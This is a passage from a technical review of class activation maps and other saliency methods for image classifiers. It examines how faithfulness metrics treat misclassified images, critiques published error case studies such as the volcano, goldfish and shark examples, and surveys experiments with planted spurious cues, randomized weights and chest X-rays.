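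This is the closest any of the four papers comes to scoring maps of wrong classes, but the result combines finding objects that are present with rejecting classes that are absent. In a picture with two labelled classes, at least three of the top five classes must be absent, so a method that rejected every map would score at least 60% on that picture. Rejecting a class may also require little information from the map, because on a pooling network a faint map may mostly reflect a low class score.

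Chattopadhyay and colleagues excluded some of the network's errors before measuring localization. They used photographs from the PASCAL VOC dataset and kept only those in which at least one of the network's top five classes had a labelled box. They then scored how well the highlighted area matched the boxes, from 0 to 1. At one threshold, Grad-CAM++ averaged 0.38 and Grad-CAM 0.28. Both methods might have averaged lower on the discarded photographs.

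### How faithfulness scores treat an error

Faithfulness tests are better suited to errors in principle, because they don't need to know where the object is. Chattopadhyay and colleagues multiplied each image by its map, which darkens everything outside the highlighted regions, and ran the network again. If Y_i is the original probability of the predicted class for image i, and O_i is its probability after the darkening, the average drop over N images is:

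Average drop = (100/N) × Σ max(0, Y_i − O_i) / Y_i

A fall from 0.8 to 0.4 is a 50% drop. With VGG-16 on the ImageNet validation set, the average drop was 36.84% for Grad-CAM++ and 46.56% for Grad-CAM, where lower is better.

The same test makes sense for a misclassified image. If the network labels a dog as a cat, a faithful "cat" map should preserve the regions that produced the wrong answer, and the probability of "cat" should stay high. But Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe the class as the "predicted (correct) label", and they give only averages over the whole dataset. If 30% of predictions are wrong, an average drop of 37% could reflect a 37% drop for right and wrong predictions alike, or 30% for the right ones and 53% for the wrong ones. In the second case, the maps would be much less reliable for the wrong predictions, which are the ones an analyst most needs them for.

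The average drop in confidence for Grad-CAM++ was 29% on ResNet-50, 37% on VGG-16 and 63% on AlexNet, so it was larger for less accurate networks. This could be because the drops are larger on misclassified images, or because weaker networks generally tend to lose confidence when part of an image is darkened. Separate averages for correct and wrong predictions would help to distinguish these explanations.

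Englebert and colleagues used two other common measures, insertion and deletion. Insertion starts with a blurred copy of the image and restores the sharp pixels in order of importance on the map. The score is the area under the curve of the class probability as the pixels return, so a high value means the top-ranked pixels quickly restore the prediction. Deletion blurs the pixels in the same order, and a low value is better. On VGG-16, their main method scored 0.61 for insertion and 0.15 for deletion, against 0.58 and 0.18 for Grad-CAM. The scores are averaged over 2,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images, again without separating correct from incorrect predictions.

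Splitting these two scores between correct and wrong predictions would take some care. The insertion curve ends at the probability the network gives the class on the full image, so a prediction made with a probability of 0.5 will usually get a lower insertion score than one made with 0.95, even if the two maps are equally faithful. If wrong predictions are less confident on average, they will score worse on insertion for that reason alone. The average drop avoids part of this problem because it divides by the original probability.

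Englebert and colleagues warn against relying on such numbers and call visual assessment the "golden standard" for comparing methods. If they are right, the choice of images matters even more, because it determines what readers assess.

### Eight maps from a retinal classifier

Studies that apply these methods to medical images also have to choose examples. In *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification*, Sherifi, Halili and Kasa-Halili (2026) trained a small network on optical coherence tomography scans, which show the retina in cross-section. The network sorts the scans into four classes: abnormal new blood vessels (CNV), swelling caused by diabetes (DME), small deposits called drusen, and normal. It misclassified 543 of 10,933 test images, for an accuracy of 95.03%.

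They then drew Grad-CAM maps for four correct and four wrong predictions, a balance that most of the CAM papers above lack. However, they took all eight images from the first ten batches of the test set, which was sorted by class, so every image showed CNV. The sample omits the other three classes, which accounted for 275 of the 543 errors.

The four errors are also not typical of the network's CNV errors. The network classified three of the scans as DME and one as drusen, whereas across all 268 misclassified CNV scans, it predicted drusen 176 times and DME 89 times. False drusen labels were its main weakness, since a quarter of its drusen predictions were wrong, but only one of the four maps shows this error.

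Sherifi and colleagues found that the maps of the wrong predictions looked less focused than those of the correct ones, with stretched or separate bright areas. They didn't measure this, and they say the examples can't establish a general difference. The wrong predictions were also mostly less confident, with probabilities of 0.938, 0.732, 0.568 and 0.541, compared with 0.891 to 0.961 for the correct ones. Scattered maps may therefore be a sign of uncertain predictions in general, including correct ones. Testing this would require maps of correct predictions with equally low confidence.

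The researchers list the restricted sample as a limitation and recommend making maps for the most common kinds of confusion. They still cite the scattered maps in their discussion as one of four observations consistent with their account of the network's errors. The confusion matrix, which counts every combination of true and predicted class, is much stronger evidence because it covers all 543 errors.

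### Why errors get so little space

The original purpose of class activation maps helps explain why papers often illustrate them with correct predictions. They began as a method for locating objects with a network trained without labelled boxes. Zhou and colleagues' main result was a top-5 localization error of 37.1% on the ImageNet test set, close to the 34.2% of an AlexNet trained with boxes. Later variants kept this goal. *Smooth Grad-CAM++* (2019), which averages gradients over many slightly altered copies of an image, also claims good localization and good results on images with repeated objects. A natural way to illustrate such a claim is to show a map covering an object, and correct predictions provide many suitable examples.

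A second reason the four papers show few errors is that the map for a class that isn't in the image has no correct location to compare it with. This is an inference, since none of the papers gives this reason. The modified pointing game offers some support, because Selvaraju and colleagues had to count rejecting the map as success when the class was absent. When they looked at such maps directly, they could say only that c-MWP highlighted "arbitrary regions" and that Grad-CAM's maps seemed more reasonable.

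A shortage of errors can explain the pattern only in some fields. Sherifi and colleagues cite a retinal classifier, OctNET, with a reported accuracy of 99.69%, which would leave about three errors in every 1,000 scans. Errors may be even rarer when researchers split their data by image, because scans from one patient can then appear in both the training and test sets. Sherifi and colleagues split theirs this way and acknowledge that it may have inflated their accuracy. Errors were plentiful on ImageNet, where VGG-16, at its usual error rate, would misclassify roughly 600 of the 2,000 images that Englebert and colleagues used.

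Finally, researchers often use maps to persuade. Englebert and colleagues write that an accurate map could convince a user that a model works properly, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues count greater trust in the network as evidence for their method. Neither group says that these aims influenced which images it printed, but they do make misclassified images awkward to include, because a clear, well-placed map could also mislead people into trusting a wrong prediction.

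## What maps of individual misclassified images have shown

CAM papers that print misclassified images mostly use them to show that a map can explain an error. Some explanations are convincing, and a few researchers tested theirs by altering the image or the network. A heatmap cannot explain some other errors, because it marks where the evidence was but not what the network responded to or what was missing.

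### A volcano labelled "sandbar"

In one VGG-16 error that Selvaraju and colleagues mapped, the network predicted "sandbar" for an image labelled "volcano". The "sandbar" map covers the foreground and the "volcano" map covers the volcano, so the evidence for each class seems to come from a sensible part of the image. For another photograph, the network predicted "syringes", which the researchers think people would struggle to explain without seeing the map. Cases like these led them to claim that seemingly unreasonable predictions have reasonable explanations.

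Selvaraju and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the result of guided backpropagation. Grad-CAM supplies the region, and guided backpropagation adds the fine detail. However, they point out that guided backpropagation gives nearly the same picture for "cat" as for "dog". The class therefore affects where a highlighted patch appears but has little effect on the lines inside it. Someone who recognises a syringe in those lines may be seeing edges that would look much the same in the map of another class.

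Two of the errors that Englebert and colleagues selected were less obvious. VGG-16 labelled a compass "chainsaw", and it labelled another image "strawberry" because of something that looked like one. When they used each Poly-CAM map as a mask, leaving only the highlighted parts of the image visible, they could make out "typical chainsaw features" in the first image and a strawberry in the second.

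The masked images are persuasive, but the mask also removes much of what would remind viewers of a compass, and viewers have already been primed by the caption to see a chainsaw. A fairer test would be to show the masked image to people who don't know the prediction and ask them to name the object. Englebert and colleagues do not report such a test.

### A goldfish labelled "roundworm"

Hartley, Sidorov and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Failure*, argue that existing maps are often most useful when the prediction is correct. Their example is a photograph of goldfish that VGG-16 labelled "roundworm". Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and three other methods all highlighted the fish, where one would expect to find evidence for "goldfish", so the maps did not clearly explain the error.

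Their alternative is to check whether each filter contributed an unusual amount for an image of that class. They calculate the importance of filter k by multiplying its activations by their gradients and averaging the products over the grid:

s_k = (1/HW) × Σ ∂z_c/∂A_k(u, v) × A_k(u, v), summed over all u and v

To test this measure, they switched off VGG-16's filters in order of importance and recorded how quickly accuracy fell. The area under the accuracy curve was 0.042, compared with 0.079 for Grad-CAM's ranking. A smaller area means the important filters were nearer the top of the ranking.

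They then run all the training images through the network and record the distribution of each filter's importance for each class. With 512 filters in the last convolutional layer and 1,000 ImageNet classes, this gives 512,000 distributions. For a misclassified image, they compare each filter's importance with its distribution for the true class. A filter causes "surprise" if its importance is above the 99.9th percentile, and "expectation" if it is below the 0.1th percentile and the filter normally matters for that class. For example, if a filter's importance exceeds 0.9 in only one goldfish image in 1,000, a value of 1.3 would be surprising.

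Finally, they locate the part of the image that most affects the unusual filter and show it beside the training images that activate the same filter most. In the goldfish photograph, the lower fish strongly activated a filter that responds to wheels. Hartley and colleagues suggest that this caused the "roundworm" label. When they blanked out the lower fish, the network classified the image correctly.

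This shows that the lower fish contributed to the error, but not that it did so through the wheel filter. The filter's importance was unusual for a goldfish, but that doesn't mean the filter raised the score for "roundworm". Hartley and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap for a picture of velvet labelled "swimming trunks". They could see why a filter for jigsaw puzzles had responded to the velvet, but not why that response favoured "swimming trunks".

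They also tried blanking out the surprising regions in every image that VGG-16 had misclassified, and corrected 5,116 of them, or about 36%. Using ordinary gradients to choose the regions corrected about 32%. However, the 5,116 includes every image corrected by at least one of 44 combinations of region size and number of regions. The best single combination corrected 1,459 images, or about 10%. They don't report how many errors blanking out random regions would correct. The method also needs the true label, so it can diagnose errors but not detect them.

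A low activation is harder to show on a map, because the feature that would have raised it may not be in the image. One misclassified photograph shows a Gila monster, a kind of lizard, on a red surface. A filter that responds to pale ground around the animal in the training images was less active than usual. When Hartley and colleagues painted the red surface white, the network classified the image correctly. A class activation map of the original photograph could have highlighted the lizard or the red surface, but not the missing pale ground.

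The researchers conclude that most errors happen because features are missing, rather than because something else in the image outweighs them. For each image, they averaged the difference between every filter's importance and its training mean for the true class. The result, which they call β, was negative for 90.2% of the images that ResNet-50 misclassified and 47.7% of those it classified correctly.

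The way pooling networks compute class scores weakens this conclusion. On ResNet-50, the filter importances sum to the class score minus its bias, all divided by HW. If the gradients are those of the class score, β is the true-class score minus its training average, on a different scale. This would explain why the two had a rank correlation of 0.999. A negative β therefore means only that the true class scored below its training average. Missing features could cause this, but so could distracting features with negative weights for the true class.

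### Looking for the filters behind an error

Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, start with the network's parameters instead of the image. They use the loss, a number that training tries to reduce and that is high when the true class gets a low probability. For each parameter, they calculate how strongly a small change would affect the loss, and then average these values within each filter. Some filters are influential for almost every image, so they subtract the filter's mean over the validation set and divide by its standard deviation:

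saliency of filter f = (g_f − μ_f) / σ_f

Here g_f is the filter's average sensitivity for this image, and μ_f and σ_f are the mean and standard deviation. A high value means the filter is unusually sensitive for this image.

To test whether these filters contribute to errors, Levin and colleagues switched them off in a ResNet-50 for each misclassified image in the ImageNet validation set. Switching off the 100 most salient filters lowered confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%, against about 7% for random filters. The salient filters therefore do contribute to errors, but switching them off corrected at most 12% of the errors, a peak reached with about 30 filters off.

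They also identified the pixels that most affect the ten most salient filters, and applied this method to a photograph of a great white shark that ResNet-50 had labelled "killer whale". The highlighted areas included a seal and a boat. Masking the seal lowered the network's confidence but did not change its answer, so the obvious explanation, that the seal looked like a killer whale, was not enough to explain the error. The network gave the right answer only when they masked all the most salient areas, including the boat.

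They then pasted the seal and the boat into 40 other shark photographs. The probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by 3.75% on average. They suggest that the network associates the combination of a sea creature and a man-made structure with killer whales, since ImageNet's killer whale photographs often contain such structures. The masking and pasting are evidence that the seal and the boat influenced the answer, but the explanation based on the training data is a plausible guess that they did not test.

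Levin and colleagues compared their maps with Grad-CAM maps of the predicted class. When the network had predicted the class of another object in the picture, both methods highlighted that object, and Grad-CAM did so more precisely. When the labelled object was alone in the picture, Grad-CAM highlighted all of it, while their method picked out details such as a dog's ears. When the background caused the error, Grad-CAM still highlighted the labelled object. In the shark photograph, Grad-CAM gave much less weight to the boat and the sky than their method did.

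Grad-CAM may still have been right about the shark, which may well have raised the "killer whale" score while raising the "great white shark" score even more. In that case, subtracting the true-class map would have removed the shark and left the regions that favoured "killer whale". Levin and colleagues used only the predicted-class map, so it is unclear whether a difference map would have highlighted the boat.

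### Six kinds of error

The published cases suggest six kinds of error. The table shows how the maps for each kind should look on a pooling network. These expectations come from the map formula, because none of the papers discussed here includes a difference map for its errors.

| Kind of error | Predicted-class map | True-class map | Predicted minus true |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Another object** | On the other object | On the labelled object | Positive on the other object, negative on the labelled one |
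| **Look-alike part** | On the part that resembles the wrong class | On the labelled object, perhaps including that part | Positive on the part |
| **Background** | On the surroundings, often on the object too | Mainly on the object | Positive on the surroundings |
| **Artifact** | On the artifact | On the object, or faint | Positive on the artifact |
| **Right region, wrong class** | On the object | On the object | Weak, or limited to details |
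| **Wrong reference label** | On the object that the network named correctly | No correct location | Positive on the object |

The volcano image is an example of an error caused by another object. The maps suggest that the foreground gave the network stronger evidence than the volcano did, but the foreground might also have scored higher because it was larger. A large area with moderate activations can produce a higher total than a small area with strong ones, and two rescaled maps don't show which total is higher.

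A recent medical study gives an example of a look-alike part. In *Deep learning-based identification of aberrant anterior tibial artery on knee MRI*, Aihara, Barros and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find an artery that runs unusually close to the shin bone, where surgeons could injure it. On scans from another hospital, the network found 35 of the 37 cases but also raised 18 false alarms. The researchers examined Grad-CAM maps of five correct detections and five false alarms from their original hospital group.

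The paper includes the map for one false alarm, an image to which the network gave a 68% probability of showing the unusual artery. The map was brightest at the back of the knee, and the paper's explanation is that the network probably mistook a normal blood vessel for the artery. This is plausible, because the maps of correct detections mostly covered the artery itself. But a ResNet of this type reduces a 224-pixel image to about 7 by 7 cells, so a bright area can contain several structures. The network might instead respond to the back of the knee in general. Masking only the vessel would help distinguish these explanations.

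This network's only output is for the presence of the unusual artery, so a difference map would add no information, as with the chest X-ray findings. In studies like this one, an analyst can learn more by keeping the negative values that Grad-CAM normally removes.

Errors caused by the background are difficult to confirm because the network may use the same background when it is right. Englebert and colleagues found that the measured importance of context also depends on the method. The version of Poly-CAM that measures the effect of removing regions highlighted context more often than the version that measures the effect of revealing them. They conclude that a single map cannot properly reflect both effects.

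Artifacts raise the same difficulty. Englebert and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on bone X-rays and drew maps for two images that it had labelled as abnormal. Only one showed a fracture, but the maps highlighted the plaster cast in both, which suggests that the network relied on the cast whether or not there was a fracture. However, Englebert and colleagues don't give the dataset's label for the X-ray without a visible fracture. If that label was also "abnormal", the prediction would have counted as correct.

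Changing the training data can test whether a classifier relies on a suspected spurious cue. When Selvaraju and colleagues balanced the training set of their doctor-and-nurse network, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%. This fits their diagnosis that the network had relied on faces and hair, but balancing the data might have improved accuracy even if the maps had been misleading.

When the network uses the right region but chooses the wrong class, the maps for the predicted and correct classes may both look sensible. Levin and colleagues found beagles and basset hounds mistaken for each other in pictures taken from above or without the dog's legs. Leg length is a major difference between the breeds, so the missing legs may explain the errors. In other dog pictures, masking the ears corrected the breed, which suggests that the ears had misled the network. The class biases, which no map shows,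 could also change the result when two classes have close scores.

A reader cannot identify an error in the reference label from the maps alone and has to check the image. Levin and colleagues show an image for which they consider the network "more correct" than the label, but its maps would look like those of another kind of error. Aihara and colleagues had selected 1,200 scans because the radiology reports mentioned the unusual artery, but when radiologists reviewed the images, they reclassified about 241 scans as normal. If the researchers had relied on the reports, many correct negative predictions would have counted as errors.

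None of these case studies shows how common each kind of error is. Levin and colleagues say that in many errors the network names another object in the picture. But they chose their examples from images in which masking the most salient 5% of pixels raised confidence in the correct class by at least 25%. That selection favours errors with a small, removable cause and misses many caused by the labelled object itself.

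### Adding words and training images

Heatmaps show where the evidence was, but two recent methods add information about what it was and how the network learned it. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, describe the evidence in words. Their method, FaithTrace, uses CLIP to connect phrases to the classifier's internal features. For each phrase, it finds the change in those features that would make the image more similar to the phrase, and then measures how much a small change in that direction would raise the class score:

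influence of phrase t = ε × (gradient of the class score) · (direction for t)

Here ε is the size of the change, and the dot product is large when the phrase's direction raises the score. For a photograph of a brambling, a kind of finch, two earlier methods returned phrases such as "birdseed", while FaithTrace returned "orange mottled plumage". For ResNet-50, 3.6% of FaithTrace's top phrases pointed in a direction that lowered the class score, compared with 25.4% for the better of the two earlier methods. This advantage is partly due to FaithTrace choosing its phrases by the same measure.

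For the volcano image, such a method could help show whether the network responded to sand, water or something else in the foreground. But FaithTrace gets its candidate phrases from two language models that are both given the class name, and only one also sees the image. If the class name is "sandbar", the candidates will mostly describe sandbars, and the real cause may not be among them. A phrase, like a region, can also raise the scores of both classes. To explain why "sandbar" scored higher than "volcano", one would have to measure how much each phrase changes the difference between the two scores.

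Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trace a prediction to particular regions of particular training images. They calculate what change to the network's parameters would reduce the loss on a training image, and do the same for the test image. The training image is helpful if the two changes point in similar directions and harmful if they point in opposite directions. A harmful image might look similar to the test image but have a different label.

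They then make a heatmap of the training image, showing which pixels most affect this similarity. The heatmap also depends on the test image. For a training picture of a person and a dog, it highlights the person when the test image is labelled "person" and the dog when the label is "dog". Bacha and George report that they used the method to find harmful training images behind misclassifications, as well as spurious cues that conventional maps had missed. They also checked the method by masking parts of the training images and retraining the network.

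This method could test whether killer whale photographs with boats influenced the network's answer for the shark. But its similarity score describes the effect of a small further update to the finished network, not the whole course of training. To confirm that the boats were responsible, researchers would still have to mask them in the training images, retrain the network and see whether the error disappeared.

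### Why a plausible story is not enough

Someone who knows both the predicted and the true class can explain almost any map. If the "sandbar" map had covered the sky, an analyst could say that photographs of sandbars usually contain a lot of sky. If it had covered the volcano, the analyst could say that the slope looked like a bank of sand. An explanation's fit with the actual map is therefore only weak evidence that the explanation is correct.

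The shark photograph shows how a heatmap alone can mislead. The seal was a natural explanation for the label "killer whale", and it did contribute to the error, but masking it did not correct the prediction. Without the masking test, Levin and colleagues might have reported the seal as the cause.

Analyses of single errors also rarely compare them with correct predictions. If the maps also highlight boats in shark photographs that the network classifies correctly, the boat alone doesn't explain this error. A masking test can show that a region affected one prediction, but not how many other errors have the same cause.

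## Experiments in which the cause of the error is known

The cause of an ordinary misclassification is unknown, so nobody can say for certain whether a map shows it. Researchers can avoid this problem by creating the fault themselves, for example by pasting a hospital tag onto every training image of one class, training on wrong labels, or overwriting the weights of a trained network. They then confirm that the network has the fault and check whether its maps show it.

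Most of these experiments tested saliency maps other than class activation maps. The best-known test of damaged weights included Grad-CAM, but the main experiments with planted cues did not.

### Damaged weights and shuffled labels

A map that explains a network should change when the network does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing the weights of trained networks, including an Inception v3 trained on ImageNet, with random numbers. They worked back from the output layer to the first layer, drawing new maps as they went.

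The maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed, even when every weight was random. Selvaraju and colleagues had used Guided Grad-CAM to explain the "sandbar" and "syringes" errors, so the fine detail in those pictures may depend little on what the network had learned. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. Its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps.

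They report that plain Grad-CAM passed the test, but it did less well on the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images and equals 1 when they are identical. By this measure, Grad-CAM's maps were among those that changed least, along with those of guided backpropagation. This may be because randomizing the output layer changes the weights that the map formula applies to the last feature maps, but not the feature maps themselves. A cell with no activation therefore stays at zero, and an object that activates many filters may stay bright. Grad-CAM depends on the weights, but a reader might not notice from the map that they are damaged.

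Tests of integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients as the image gradually emerges from a blank one, showed that a visual check can mislead. The outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. But when the maps kept their positive and negative signs, the rank correlation between the old and new maps fell to zero almost immediately.

In a second test, networks were trained on small images of digits and clothing with shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such networks can only guess the labels of new images. Their Grad-CAM maps were more disconnected than those of networks trained on correct labels, but guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the digits.

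*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the result of the weight test depends on the task. If an image contains a single object, a map may cover that object whether or not the network has learned anything. The paper therefore used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these images because it highlighted the right object and its maps differed from those of a random network. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first appeared.

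Passing the test doesn't prove much either. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes it as a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. Researchers still use it this way. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a vision transformer and found that the maps changed greatly once all the blocks had random weights.

Random weights are easy to detect without a map because the network's accuracy collapses. A spurious cue is harder to notice because a network that relies on it can score very well on test images that contain the same cue.

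### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a small convolutional network to tell birds from dogs. They placed every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network classified backgrounds without animals with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned to use the background.

They compared the maps from 15 methods, not including Grad-CAM, with an ideal map that covered only the background. The SSIM was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 of the methods and below 0.08 for the other two. A second comparison gave much higher values, from 0.78 to 0.98, but its reference came partly from each method's own map of the empty background. A high value may therefore mean only that adding the animal changed the map little. Still, most of the methods did mark the background.

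The maps were much less useful for finding wrong labels. The researchers flipped 10% of the training labels. For each mislabelled image, they compared the map from a network trained on the wrong label with the map from a network trained on the right one. The SSIM between the two maps was between 0.73 and 0.99, so an analyst would have struggled to tell them apart.

The maps also looked normal when the network was processing unfamiliar images. For images of clothing, gradient maps from a network trained on handwritten digits had an SSIM of 0.70 with those from a network trained on clothing. The pixel rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.001), but a person looking at the two maps wouldn't see that.

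Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people, most of whom had some experience with machine learning, to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. The participants saw dog photographs with the predicted breeds and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the network for sale. The table gives the median ratings for three of the networks.

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
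|---|---|---|---|
| **Normal** | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| **Trained with a different background for each breed** | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Trained on random labels** | 1 | 2 | 1 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of an image. Participants rejected the network trained on random labels mainly because its predictions were obviously wrong. The network that relied on backgrounds is a better test of the maps, because the test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training ones, so its predictions were probably mostly right. Most participants said its maps did not highlight the part they expected, but they didn't reject it as firmly as the other faulty networks.

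The researchers conclude that people relied mainly on the predictions. That seems right for the random labels, but the gradient and SmoothGrad ratings for the background network were still two points below those for the normal one. The maps may have helped there, but the study had no condition without them, so it can't show how much of the difference they caused.

### A hospital tag and a blurred background

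The participants in that study were judging a fairly conspicuous cue. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether saliency maps would also help someone who didn't know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class in each dataset.

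To confirm that a network relied on a cue, they added the cue to images that the network had not assigned to the affected class and counted how many changed to that class. They called a network spurious if more than 85% of the images changed and normal if fewer than 10% changed for every cue and class. They then tested four saliency methods, again not including Grad-CAM, by comparing the maps with an ideal map that marked only the cue. The table gives the average SSIM for networks that estimated a child's age group from a hand X-ray.

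| Method | Tag, network relies on it | Tag, network ignores it | Blur, network relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gradient** | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| **SmoothGrad** | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| **Integrated gradients** | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| **Guided backpropagation** | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it and, to a lesser extent, when the network ignored it. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps even matched the tag slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). An analyst who sees a highlighted tag therefore can't be sure that it affected the prediction.

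All four methods did poorly on blur in this comparison. However, an appendix table gives much higher values for blur on the hand X-rays, from 0.49 to 0.92, for what appears to be the same comparison, so the difference between tags and blur is less certain than it seems from the main results. Adebayo and colleagues do cite independent support from Yilun Zhou, Serena Booth and others, who found in 2021 that saliency methods were ineffective for cues people can't readily see.

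An analyst who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. For such hand X-rays, the maps from the spurious and normal networks had an SSIM of 0.35 to 0.39 with three of the methods and 0.75 with guided backpropagation. The researchers conclude that these maps would not reveal the problem. On their scale, values between 0.2 and 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the maps from the first three methods did differ. But an analyst usually has no normal network to compare with, and a map can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

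Real networks can also combine several cues. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, built a benchmark of artificial images called SMERF to test saliency methods in such cases. In one example, the network must use two boxes to identify a letter. Because Kim and colleagues control which images appear with which labels, they can make a network learn a particular rule, verify that it has, and compare its maps with that rule. According to Adebayo and colleagues, the methods often highlighted irrelevant features even in simple settings, and their performance varied widely between tasks.

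*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) proposed new tests of faithfulness and used a planted background to check them. It trained a network with this known spurious cue, and the tests favoured the methods that revealed it. However, this checks the tests on only one simple fault.

### Crosses and chest X-rays

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) used artificial images and two sets of chest X-rays to test whether networks that fail on new data because they rely on a spurious cue predict better when their maps are moved onto the right region. They initially assumed that the maps would be informative, but came to doubt it.

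The network had to classify artificial images by whether they contained one cross or two. Every training image also had a small box in a bottom corner, on one side for one cross and on the other for two, so the network could classify them all correctly without using the crosses. The researchers swapped the sides in the validation and test images.

In the first X-ray task, the network had to recognise an enlarged heart in images from two collections, PadChest and NIH ChestX-ray8. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from PadChest, while in the test set 90% came from NIH. The researchers used equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, and equal numbers from each collection. The network could therefore do well in training by learning which collection an image came from.

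The second task was to recognise pneumonia. X-rays can pass through the chest from front to back or from back to front, and the direction changes how the whole image looks. In the training set, 90% of the pneumonia cases were X-rayed in one direction, while most of those in the test set were X-rayed in the other.

Viviano and colleagues compared ordinary training of a ResNet-18 with five methods that use a mask of the relevant region. For pneumonia, the masks were boxes that experts had drawn around the signs of disease. For the heart task, the mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image, because earlier networks had used differences around the shoulders.

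- **Masked** shuffles the pixels outside the region during training, but tests the network on complete images.
- **ActDiff** penalises differences between the network's internal features for the complete image and for the shuffled version.
- **Adversarial** trains a second network to tell these two sets of features apart, while the classifier learns to make them indistinguishable.
- **GradMask** penalises gradients outside the region, using the difference between the two class scores.
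- **Right for the Right Reasons (RRR)** also penalises gradients outside the region, but uses the log-probabilities of both classes.

They measured generalization by the AUC, the chance that the network scores a random sick patient higher than a random healthy one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value near 0 means the network almost always scores the healthy patient higher. To measure the maps, they kept as many of the brightest pixels as there were in the mask, then divided the area shared by these pixels and the mask by the total area covered by either.

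On the artificial images, ordinary training gave a validation AUC of about 0, as expected for a network that relies entirely on the box. Networks trained with ActDiff or Adversarial learned the crosses, and their maps moved away from the box. Networks whose maps overlapped more with the crosses generally had a higher AUC. The Masked networks were an exception, because they also learned to recognise the crosses but their maps still highlighted the box.

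The table gives results for the X-ray tasks, averaged over ten training runs. The three overlap values are for input gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion, in that order.

| Training method | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 0.70 | 0.40 / 0.33 / 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.08 |
| **Masked** | 0.77 | 0.38 / 0.38 / 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.04 |
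| **ActDiff** | 0.73 | 0.62 / 0.58 / 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 / 0.02 / 0.04 |
| **Adversarial** | 0.68 | 0.36 / 0.32 / 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.07 |
| **GradMask** | 0.74 | 0.57 / 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.17 / 0.08 / 0.08 |
| **RRR** | 0.57 | 0.38 / 0.33 / 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.11 / 0.05 / 0.08 |

On the pneumonia task, the network trained with ActDiff had the highest AUC, 0.68, compared with 0.20 for ordinary training. But its maps overlapped less with the expert boxes than those from ordinary training by all three measures. GradMask produced the highest overlap for input gradients, but its AUC was no better than guessing. On the heart task, Masked had the highest AUC, although its overlap was well below that of ActDiff and GradMask.

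The overlap values are not comparable between the two tasks, because the masks differ in size. A map that selects pixels at random will have an overlap of about 0.33 with a mask that covers half the image, but about 0.05 with one that covers a tenth. Some of the pneumonia maps may therefore have been little better than random at finding the marked region.

The maps did contain some information about the planted fault, because with ordinary training they were worse on average when the network was faulty. When disease and collection were not linked, the heart network's AUC was 0.93 and its input-gradient overlap was 0.48. With the link, these fell to 0.70 and 0.40. For pneumonia, the AUC was 0.76 and the overlap 0.17 when disease and view were not linked, and 0.20 and 0.10 when they were. But without a normal network for comparison, an analyst would have had no reason to consider an overlap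 of 0.40 a warning sign.

Viviano and colleagues also averaged the integrated-gradients maps of correct and wrong predictions separately. The two averages looked clearly different on the artificial images, but the researchers saw no obvious difference on either X-ray task. Averaging works well when the cue is always in the same place, like the box, but may hide cues that move from image to image. It also can't show whether a map could help detect a single wrong prediction at a new hospital.

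These results apply to class activation maps only by analogy, because the study used input gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion. It also used small datasets with large differences between training and testing data, and the researchers caution against generalising too far. Even so, the results suggest that any heatmap would be limited because the cause of poor generalization "may not always be spatially defined".

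### Cues without a place of their own

A hospital tag, a watermark or a box in the corner of an image is in a different place from the evidence the network should use, so if a faithful map highlights it, a reader can see that something is wrong. The faces that misled the nurse classifier of Selvaraju and colleagues were also separate from the relevant evidence, and Grad-CAM highlighted them.

Other cues appear in the same place as the correct evidence. If every cat in a training set has stripes, the network might learn to recognise the stripes and ignore the shape of the animal. Its "cat" map would still cover the cat's body and would look the same as the map of a network that had learned the right features. The fault would show only when the network labelled something else with stripes as a cat.

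Contrast can be even harder to detect because it affects the whole image. Suppose an X-ray network has one feature map that responds to the outline of the heart, with a weight of 1 and a bias of −1.2. The network classifies the heart as enlarged if the score is positive. A second hospital's scanner produces images with higher contrast, which raises every activation by 50%.

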